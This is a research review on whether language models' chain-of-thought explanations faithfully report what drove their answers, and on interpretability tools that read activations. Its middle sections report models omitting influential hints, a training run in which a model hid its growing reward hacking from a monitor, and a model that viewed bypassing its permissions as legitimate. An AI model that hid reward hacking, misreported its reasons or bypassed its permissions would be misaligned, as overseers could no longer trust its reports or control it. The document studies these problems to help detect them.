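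One of their medical questions describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and food. The model has to choose the best long-term treatment. These are three of the scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Concept | Causal effect | How often explanations cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
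| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

The causal effect here is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For scale, if a model has only two options and the probability of one falls from 90% to 60%, the divergence is about 0.31. Mental status had the largest effect of any concept in the question, but Claude never cited it in its explanations. Instead, it nearly always cited two concepts with much smaller effects. A doctor who read the explanations could reasonably think that vital signs mattered more than mental status.

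This is a better case for "unfaithful" than failing to mention one planted hint, because the explanations get the order of importance wrong. But the evidence for this particular question is weak. The faithfulness score is −0.27, with a 90% interval of −0.75 to 0.22, so a modest positive correlation is also possible. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, which is common in medical records, where removing one detail may change what the others suggest.

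Grice's account also gives reasons not to treat every omission as a misrepresentation. A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a phrase, but adding one doesn't make a false sentence true. If the model had written "Among other things, the normal ECG counted against disease", the doctor would know that the list was incomplete. The explanation would be less misleading, though no better at predicting the effect of angina.

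Implicature also depends on the listener assuming that the speaker knows the missing information. In another of Grice's examples, someone asks where a friend lives and hears "somewhere in the south of France". The listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town and was vague to avoid saying something without evidence. If a model can't identify what influenced its answer, it might omit an influence for the same reason, but readers who don't know this will still take the omission to mean that nothing else mattered.

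Some evidence suggests that models lack this knowledge, at least for inserted words. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* asked two models whether an inserted word had changed their answer. Before training, the correlation between their replies and the truth was −0.013 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.110 for Qwen3-8B, little or no better than guessing. These are small models, and larger ones may do better, but it would be odd to accuse a model like these of concealing the effect of an inserted word such as "grayish". Hints are different, because many chains of thought refer to them explicitly.

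### The case for "incomplete"

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models leave out influential hints. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought that led to a hinted answer did not mention the hint. But they argue that this doesn't make the chains unfaithful, because any short account of a network's computation leaves things out, and what it does say may still be correct.

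A forum post called *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* makes a similar point about people. A hard decision can depend on a huge number of factors, including some the person isn't aware of. Nobody expects a human explanation to list them all, and the post asks why anyone should expect more of a language model.

The need for brevity is a good reason not to list every cause, but it works less well as a defense of omissions in hint tests. A summary normally drops the least important details first. Hint tests count only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, so the hint apparently made the difference. An explanation that keeps minor considerations but omits the hint is a bad summary, and the need for brevity doesn't explain the omission.

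One of the three kinds of evidence Zaman and Srivastava offer for their view comes from applying other faithfulness tests to the chains that failed the hint test. When they replaced such chains with three dots, many answers changed. They also used the unlearning test, which removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's parameters. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer. This standard is lenient because one such step is enough, even if many others made no difference. Both tests can show that an answer depends on the text or on the knowledge behind it, but not that the text gives the reader the right idea of what caused the answer.

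### Sampling more explanations

Their second argument is that a model that sometimes mentions a hint must be able to report it. They sampled 128 chains of thought for each question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ such chains mentions the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

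Here $n$ is the number of chains that end in the hinted answer, $c$ is the number of those that mention the hint, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. The fraction of binomial coefficients is the chance that none of $k$ chains chosen at random from the $n$ mentions the hint.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, extra samples helped a lot for gemma-3-4b-it and moderately for the other two small models. Extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in the metadata or marked by black squares next to an option. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation, but not a formatting cue, as worth acknowledging.

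That explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. For the larger Qwen-3-32B, faithful@k rose with all three kinds of hint, though the increase was largest for the professor hint. In Young's tests of 12 reasoning models, the models acknowledged hints based on someone's opinion 53.9% of the time, the second-lowest rate for any kind of hint. The lowest was 35.5%, for hints that appealed to consistency. Whether a model mentions a hint seems to depend on the model and its training as well as on the kind of hint.

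Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that faithful@k cherry-picks, because the model might be faithful only occasionally and repeated sampling would pick up those occasions. They reply that the steady rise with $k$ fits incomplete reporting better than random faithfulness. But faithful@k can't fall as $k$ grows, whatever the reason for the mentions, because a larger sample only adds chances to find one. They also argue that random faithfulness should produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but it need not, as the following calculation shows. The calculation assumes that each chain mentions the hint at random, with the same probability on every question.

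| Chance that one chain mentions the hint | At least one of 4 | At least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 43% | 89% |
| 3% | 11% | 39% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 3% |

These three rows roughly reproduce the steep, moderate and nearly flat results. Differences in how often models mention each hint are enough to explain the different curves, so we can't tell from their shapes why the other chains don't mention the hint.

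More samples also don't give any single chain more space, and 87% of the chains in the first row would still leave out the hint. If lack of space caused the omissions, chains that omit the hint should be shorter or more compressed. Young reports that in the 2025 study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, they were longer than chains that acknowledged it. This isn't decisive, since models may write more on hard questions and also be more easily swayed by hints on them. Zaman and Srivastava cite other work in which models trained to reason at greater length disclosed more hints.

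Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This result is harder to explain by compression, because a helpful hint takes no more words to mention than a harmful one.

Occasional mentions of a cause therefore don't establish that the explanations omitting it are merely compressed. They show that the model can put the influence into words, at least in some runs, which makes it less likely that the model left it out of the others because it was unaware of it. But in those other runs the model may have compressed its reasoning, reasoned differently, or learned not to mention such influences. Zaman and Srivastava themselves note that faithful@k can't distinguish an incomplete account of one line of reasoning from an account that leaves out a second line.

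Zaman and Srivastava also relied on a language model to detect mentions of the hint. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the dots test and the unlearning test on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. That doesn't resolve the problem for faithful@k, which counts a success if there is even one false detection among 16 chains.

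### Can a silent explanation carry a hint's effect?

The third argument uses causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into a direct part and a part that passes through something in between. Here the hint is the cause, and the chain of thought is in between. Let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer, $x$ the original question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the chains of thought the model writes for each. The two effects are

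$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)]$$

$$\text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)]$$

The researchers measure the direct effect by adding the hint to the question but keeping the chain the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect effect by leaving the hint out of the question but inserting the chain the model wrote after seeing the hint. If that chain never mentions the professor and still makes the professor's answer more likely, it must carry some of the hint's influence in another form.

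With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect on two datasets for gemma-3-4b-it, while the indirect effect was larger on two for Llama-3-8B. Direct effects were generally larger when the hint was in the metadata, which gives away the answer, and indirect effects were generally larger when the hint consisted of black squares. For Qwen-3-32B with metadata hints, the indirect effect was negative, so the chains of thought written with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely.

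These results are good evidence that a chain that omits the hint isn't always written to justify a decision the model has already made. But a rationalisation can have an indirect effect too. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for option C, and the argument then makes C more likely. The hint has influenced the answer through the chain, and a reader will still think the argument came from the question alone. Mediation therefore supports faithfulness on the dependence reading, but it doesn't answer the objection that the explanation misleads readers about why the model chose C.

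### How complete does an explanation have to be?

Barez and colleagues make completeness part of faithfulness. They require an explanation to be sound, to contain reasons that the conclusion depends on, and to disclose all the relevant causes. They include the last requirement because people rely on explanations to understand and predict what a model will do. A doctor who hears only about the ECG can't do that for a patient with angina, even if the remark about the ECG is correct.

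Barez and colleagues' position is closer to Zaman and Srivastava's than the titles of the two papers suggest. Barez and colleagues accept a chain of thought that doesn't match the network's computation one-to-one, as long as it gives enough insight into the model's reasoning for the task. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and they accept the hint test as a measure of whether models report a known influence. The remaining disagreement is about which causes an explanation must include to count as faithful.

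Barez and colleagues' answer matches how people use explanations, but it depends on the word "relevant", which they don't define precisely. Their requirement of soundness is also questionable. If a model chose an answer because of a silly rule and reported that rule accurately, its explanation would not meet their definition, even though the reader would learn exactly what went wrong.

The size of the omitted cause, relative to the causes the explanation names, is a more useful guide than whether something was omitted. If the heart-disease model's explanation named angina but left out a cholesterol reading that moved the probability by 0.01, it would be incomplete, but that would hardly be a criticism. In the case of the collapsed 19-year-old, if the estimates are right, the explanations named two minor influences and left out the largest. Calling them merely incomplete would hide that they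 point readers to the wrong causes. This is still a different fault from inventing a cause, and researchers should report the two separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that explanations with such gaps can still be useful for some purposes.

### Silence produced by training

Even the forum post that defends chains of thought predicts that they will become unfaithful when training discourages a model from revealing its reasoning. Google has reported evidence of this for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The evidence comes from a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning.

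*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

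If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and acknowledged hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80. The model would still have acknowledged most of its hacks, but a monitor that searched for acknowledgements would have reported fewer hacks although the total had risen.

In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline in mentions in the other run. The need to compress a complicated computation was presumably the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference. But a reader who saw only one chain of thought from the end of training, with no mention of hacking, couldn't tell whether this pressure had removed the mention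 or the model would have left it out anyway. To find out, the reader would have to compare training runs or earlier and later versions of the model.

Training can teach a model to detect an influence on its answer when asked directly, without teaching it to disclose that influence in its explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* first trained models to detect whether an inserted word had changed their answer. On new examples, the correlation between their replies and the truth rose to 0.537 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.552 for Qwen3-8B. But when asked to explain their answers, these models still didn't mention the influential words, and often wrote that the word had not affected the decision.

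The researchers then rewarded models for mentioning a word if and only if it had changed the answer. The correlation between influence and mention reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. The models didn't achieve this by copying more of the input. Their explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the word, so part of the improvement came with a loss of context that a reader might have wanted.

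The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers labeled the influential words only once, using the untrained model, and didn't update the labels as training changed the model. They warn that the model's decisions may have drifted toward the old labels, which would raise the score even if disclosure didn't improve. For a second kind of insertion, a user's opinion about the answer, the paper reports the same pair of scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for detection and disclosure. An exact match is unlikely, so one pair may be a reporting error.

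Training a model to disclose one kind of influence did little to make it disclose the other. Llama trained on inserted words reached a correlation of only 0.178 on user opinions. Training on user opinions did not transfer to inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. This limits such training as a way to prevent omissions in practice, because the reward covers only a factor that a researcher has inserted. A heart-disease model could learn to mention an inserted symptom whenever that symptom changed the diagnosis and still omit an influential detail already in the patient's record.

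## Explanations of a network's internal parts

Interpretability researchers can look for influences that a model doesn't mention by examining the network itself. They describe its individual parts, or pick out a small group of parts that seems to do a particular job. These explanations don't rely on the model's account of itself, but they can also fail to predict the effect of a change.

### Descriptions of neurons and features

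A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network. It produces a number, called its activation, for each token (a word or part of a word) that the network reads. Sparse autoencoders find features, which are patterns across many neurons that also have activations. Networks have far too many neurons and features for people to examine by hand, so researchers use language models to describe them.

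Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tested GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what activates each neuron, then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on a set of passages. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

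The descriptions cover only what makes a neuron active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause the network to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The description "active on full stops" is correct either way, but it doesn't help anyone predict what would happen if they switched the neuron off.

Even a high-scoring description can still be wrong about what activates the neuron. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the examples its description covered, and the description covered only 50% of the examples on which the neuron was active. One neuron described as responding to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not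 to "Thursday" in another.

The original score missed such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Few passages contain "2001", so five random passages will almost never include it, leaving the false half of the description untested.

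### Predicting what a part does

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that affect the network's output. In their example, a network correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They then replace a neuron's activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year to the rest of the network, the answer should change to 2001.

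They ran tests of this kind on tasks such as converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. On most tasks, changing the neurons the descriptions pointed to had about as much effect as changing the same number of random neurons. Changing neurons described as responding to numbers had more effect than changing random ones. They found no task where changing a single neuron changed the network's behaviour in the expected way.

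Whether this makes the descriptions false depends on what they mean. GPT-4 wrote them from activations alone, so "years" may mean only that the neuron is active on years. Huang and colleagues take it to mean that the network uses the neuron to represent years. On the narrower reading, a description can be true without predicting what the intervention will do.

But inaccuracy probably played a part too. When the researchers selected neurons directly by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words in the task, the effects were much larger. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. This selection also relied only on when neurons were active, so more accurate descriptions might have helped identify the right groups.

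Other researchers describe features by their effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither fact alone shows that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

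Gur-Arieh and colleagues test a description of a feature by amplifying that feature while the model continues a neutral opening such as "I think". They do the same with two random features, then ask a judge model which of the three sets of texts fits the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Descriptions based on the words a feature promotes did better on this test, while descriptions based on the inputs that activate it did better at predicting activations. These gaps were often large, up to 15% to 30%. Combining both kinds of information generally gave the best results on both tests.

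Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, use a score that also penalises vague descriptions. They amplify a feature and record which words become more likely and which become less likely:

$$S_{\text{out}}=\text{coverage}-\text{penalty}$$

Coverage is the share of the total increase in word scores that falls on words fitting the description. The penalty is the total decrease in the scores of words that fit the description, divided by the same total increase. Suppose amplifying a feature raises the scores of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "kitten" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 3. The description "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Adjectives" also covers "fierce", which adds a penalty of 3/6, so it scores 5/6 − 3/6, or 0.33, which is below the pass mark of 0.5.

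Liu and colleagues' system averaged 0.67 on this score, compared with 0.28 for one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' methods on the same 100 features. The comparison favours the newer system because it revises its descriptions using feedback from this score.

They then took 215 features of Gemma-2-2B that had good descriptions of both their activating inputs and their effects, and compared the two descriptions of each feature.

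| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features | Example: active on | Example: amplifying it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "Progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The two descriptions differ in meaning for 70.7% of the features, but the input description can still help predict the effects of some of these. Someone who knows that a feature is active on tourism could reasonably guess that it promotes holiday destinations. They would not guess that a feature for "progress" promotes British usage. Some effects are hard to guess even when the two descriptions are related, such as those of a feature that is active on "alone" and promotes "disgusting" and "cruel".

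*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that features in the early layers of two Gemma 2 models have high input scores, while high output scores appear only in later layers.

### Circuits

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that researchers propose to explain a particular behaviour, such as completing "Paris is the capital of" with "France". To test a circuit, they disable the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour remains. One common measure is the difference between the scores the network gives to two answers, here "France" and "Italy". Researchers call the circuit faithful if this difference stays about the same.

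The result can depend on what replaces the disabled parts. In an invented example, parts A, B and C of a network contribute 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4 points to the difference, which totals 4.0. The proposed circuit is part A alone.

| Values used for B and C | A | B | C | Total | Share of difference preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 100% |
| Zero | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 60% |
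| Averages over other French cities | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 95% |
| Values from "Rome is the capital of" | 2.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |

Setting B and C to zero removes everything they contribute. Replacing their values with averages over French cities keeps most of their contribution, so this version tests only whether their specific response to Paris matters. With the values from the Rome sentence, B and C push the output towards Italy, and A has to outweigh them. The claim "Part A produces the answer" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the replacement, and a circuit that fails one version of the test may pass another.

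Experiments on real networks have shown similar sensitivity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites Zhang and Nanda, who found that the results of replacing activations depend on the experimental design, and Méloux and colleagues, who found that minor experimental choices can change which circuit a method finds.

A circuit can also preserve the output perfectly and still fail to predict the effect of an intervention. For instance, it may leave out a backup part of the network. The circuit then implies that changing the backup has no effect, even though forcing it on could change the answer.

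### Testing tools that read activations

Descriptions of features are often only a means to an end, which is to explain why a model behaved as it did. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read activations help with this. They used their pipeline CHIVE, which produced the randomNum example, to find unexpected behaviours and test their causes. It has four steps:

1. The explained model answers several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, 30 times each.
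2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one, it writes a yes/no question that another model uses to detect the behaviour.
3. Claude runs about 10 to 15 experiments to find the cause. Each experiment edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A judge model rates how well the experiments support Claude's explanation. The researchers keep investigations with an average rating of at least 8 out of 10.

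Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results of the experiments, because many of Claude's explanations probably miss a cause or get one partly wrong. From each investigation, they take up to four claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out claims that fall in between. For example, renaming the parameters of randomNum reduced the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is labelled true. The false claims are plausible too, since Claude thought each of them worth testing.

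The researchers also removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed several things at once, and results they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

A predictor then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
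- A natural language autoencoder describes the activation at each selected token in words.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at each selected token, with a description of each.

The table gives the AUC of three predictors for telling true claims from false ones.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
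| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The researchers also found no improvement when they explained Qwen3-8B instead, allowed more requests, or had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight.

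The predictors could read activations but not change them or the prompt, because changing either would have come close to running the experiment itself. The results therefore don't apply to methods that intervene on a network, such as circuit discovery.

### Silent and misleading outputs

To find out why the tools didn't help, Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. A judge model searched the descriptions for any explicit statement that the edited factor caused the behaviour, and found one for only three claims (0.6%). The share rose to 1.2% when the judge checked the descriptions of every token in the conversation. The descriptions usually mentioned both the factor and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. On this evidence, the descriptions are mostly uninformative about causes, which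 is a different fault from being false.

Weaker hints were more common. The judge found some support for the claimed cause in 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. If a predictor has no other information and starts at 50%, the absence of a hint should lower its estimate to about 43% (0.53 / (0.53 + 0.70)). If it already has the conversation, the presence or absence of a hint should barely change its estimate, because the hints mostly repeat what the conversation contains. Adding them to predictions based on the conversation alone raised the AUC by only 0.001.

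The autoencoder's descriptions changed Claude Opus 4.8's yes-or-no answers for 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and over 80% of these changes were toward "the edit has no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Claude seems to have treated the lack of a stated cause as evidence that there was no cause, even though the autoencoder's descriptions almost never state one.

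Two cases from earlier runs show the difference between an output that omits the relevant information and one that misleads. In the first, Gemma had to write a script introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". It invented a story about the actor's secret donations to charity. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity story. The autoencoder's description of the activation at "Crew" was about a 1960s television show and didn't mention giving. Given this description, the predictor wrongly lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 34% to 20%.

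In the second case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the researchers changed the default, Gemma stopped choosing xqc. But the autoencoder's descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers. Since xqc is one, the predictor attributed the choice to fame and lowered its probability from 56% to 32%.

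The second output misled the predictor, but it may still have described the activation accurately. Gemma could have represented xqc as a famous streamer while copying the name from the prompt. The mistake was to infer that Gemma chose the name because of that representation. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it can show that this inference was wrong, but not that the description was wrong.

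The outputs did sometimes help. Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to "prevent compiler optimizations". The autoencoder gave the same phrase at every token of the explanation and nothing about the surrounding code. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association and would repeat it without the surrounding code.

CHIVE found similar failures in chains of thought. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. With the show moved from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 answers, so popularity was at best a minor cause of the choice. In another case, a user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. Qwen portrayed him as seeking peace in 29 of 30 answers, but 27 of the 30 chains of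 thought contained nothing about how to portray him.

### What the results mean for real investigations

The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a secret and asked an investigator to find it. In such a test, a strange concept that appears in the activations but not in the prompt is a good clue. But the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, and the activations also represent everything else in the prompt.

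Anthropic uses these tools in system cards, the reports it publishes about its new models. In one system card, it concluded from them that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as a legitimate strategy. In a summary of their work, Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions without that view, which is a claim about causes. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. They also acknowledge that the tools may work better on the behaviours in system cards, which tend to be more sophisticated than those in CHIVE.

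Supporters of the tools often argue that they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model included the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The test was small, and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, but it suggests that identifying the right hypothesis is often harder than coming up with it.

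### Training models to predict the effects of changes

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims as training data. They trained two Qwen models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their own behaviour, using about 37,000 claims for the smaller model and 40,000 for the larger one. They then tested the models on planted hints and user opinions, which the training hadn't targeted. The question was whether the model would have answered differently without the hint or opinion. These accuracy figures are approximate, calculated from the reported error rates:

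| Model and influence | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, hint in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hint in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training on a wide range of behaviours carried over to a new kind of test. The larger model did worse on opinions partly because it rarely answered yes. Even after training, it recognised only 11% of the opinions that had changed its answer.

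Training the models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited the user's opinion in 1% of its explanations, whether or not the opinion had changed its answer. Afterwards, it credited the opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 82% of cases where it hadn't. A test that counted only omissions would show a large improvement, but the explanations were still almost useless for telling the two cases apart.

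In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the effects of changes inside a network. In one task, the researchers take a network completing "Paris is the capital of" and replace one of its activations with the corresponding activation from "Rome is the capital of". The trained model, or explainer, receives the replacement activation and predicts whether the answer will change, and to what. In a second task, it predicts what happens when the researchers remove a hint from an exam question.

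The table shows how often three explainers predicted the exact result for Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Replacing an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Both trained explainers did far better than the untrained one, and Qwen predicted its own results better than Llama did. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals. Karvonen and colleagues tested the same pair of models on CHIVE's claims and found no advantage. When both models were trained on the same data about one of them, they predicted its behaviour equally well. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ. They suggest that CHIVE may cover so many kinds of behaviour that the models were still learning general patterns, and that an advantage would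 appear only with more data.

Similarity between models may account for part of the advantage. Li and colleagues also trained explainers to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge model rated how closely the explainers' descriptions matched existing ones. The older, closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B did on its own features (76.2), while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

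These explainers are informative about the interventions they are trained on, but an output such as "the answer changes to Italy" predicts the effect without giving a reason for it. The feature descriptions have the opposite limitation because, like those of Bills and colleagues, they describe what activates a feature but not what the feature does.

### Comparing explanations with those of a random network

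In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many areas without correcting for matches that occur by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It cites a study by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in such networks.

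*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes applying the same method to many randomised copies of a network and checking how often they give an equally good result. With $B$ copies, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\left[T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\right]}{B+1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the explanation's score on the real network and $T_b$ is the score on copy $b$. If 3 of 100 random copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, it is 1/101, or about 0.01.

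The researchers tried this with probes, simple classifiers that predict something about a text from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT did better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random copies. Only the middle layers did significantly better than their random copies at identifying parts of speech.

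A random network can pass on information that is already in the words, such as "terrible" in a bad review. The statement "this layer contains information about sentiment" can therefore be true of both a trained network and a random one, so it doesn't show that training taught the network to compute sentiment there. If removing that information didn't change the network's behaviour, the statement would still be accurate, but the claim that the network used the information would be in doubt.

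The researchers acknowledge that beating a random network is a weak test. The hints in the natural language autoencoder's descriptions were more common for true claims than for false ones, so they contained some information. But they did not outperform a predictor given only the conversation, which is a harder comparison. Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards don't include this comparison, so readers can't tell how much the tools added.

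Statistical tests also can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. If several circuits preserve a network's output, all of them may beat the random copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set instead of picking one, and looking for further interventions where the circuits' predictions differ.

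## Whether a failed prediction proves an explanation unfaithful

Someone who reads an explanation, predicts the effect of an edit and gets it wrong may conclude that the explanation was unfaithful. The full argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. A faithful explanation implies how the system will respond to the tested change.
2. The predictor correctly worked out what the explanation implied.
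3. The metric recorded the system's real response.
4. The recorded response differed from the prediction.
5. Therefore, the explanation is unfaithful.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, but the experimenter observes only the mismatch in premise 4. That mismatch shows that the explanation is unfaithful or that at least one of the first three premises is wrong.

Under premise 1, a faithful explanation must contain enough information to determine the edit's effect, and what it implies must be correct. In the heart-disease example, only the false explanation implies something incorrect, but under premise 1 as it stands, the vague and partial ones are unfaithful too.

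### Does a true explanation have to predict?

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar premise since the 1940s. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, described a scientific explanation as an argument. Its premises are particular conditions, $C_1$ to $C_k$, and general laws, $L_1$ to $L_r$, and its conclusion $E$ describes the event:

$$C_1,\dots,C_k,\;L_1,\dots,L_r\;\vdash\;E$$

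The symbol $\vdash$ means that $E$ follows logically. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises fast. The glass warms first and expands, leaving more room for the mercury, so its level drops. Once the heat reaches the mercury, it expands more than the glass did, and the level rises. Someone who knew the laws of expansion and the set-up could have predicted both movements. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanations and predictions have the same logical form, and that an explanation is "fully adequate" only if it could have been used to predict the event.

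Hempel and Oppenheim did not conclude that an explanation is false if it can't predict the event it explains. People say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, although nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone. Hempel and Oppenheim call this explanation incomplete. So even on the view most favourable to premise 1, an explanation that doesn't predict may be either false or incomplete.

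Seventeen years later, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel divided the thesis into two claims. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but doubted the second, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. For example, experiments can give us strong reason to expect a metal's electrical resistance to rise with temperature without explaining why it does.

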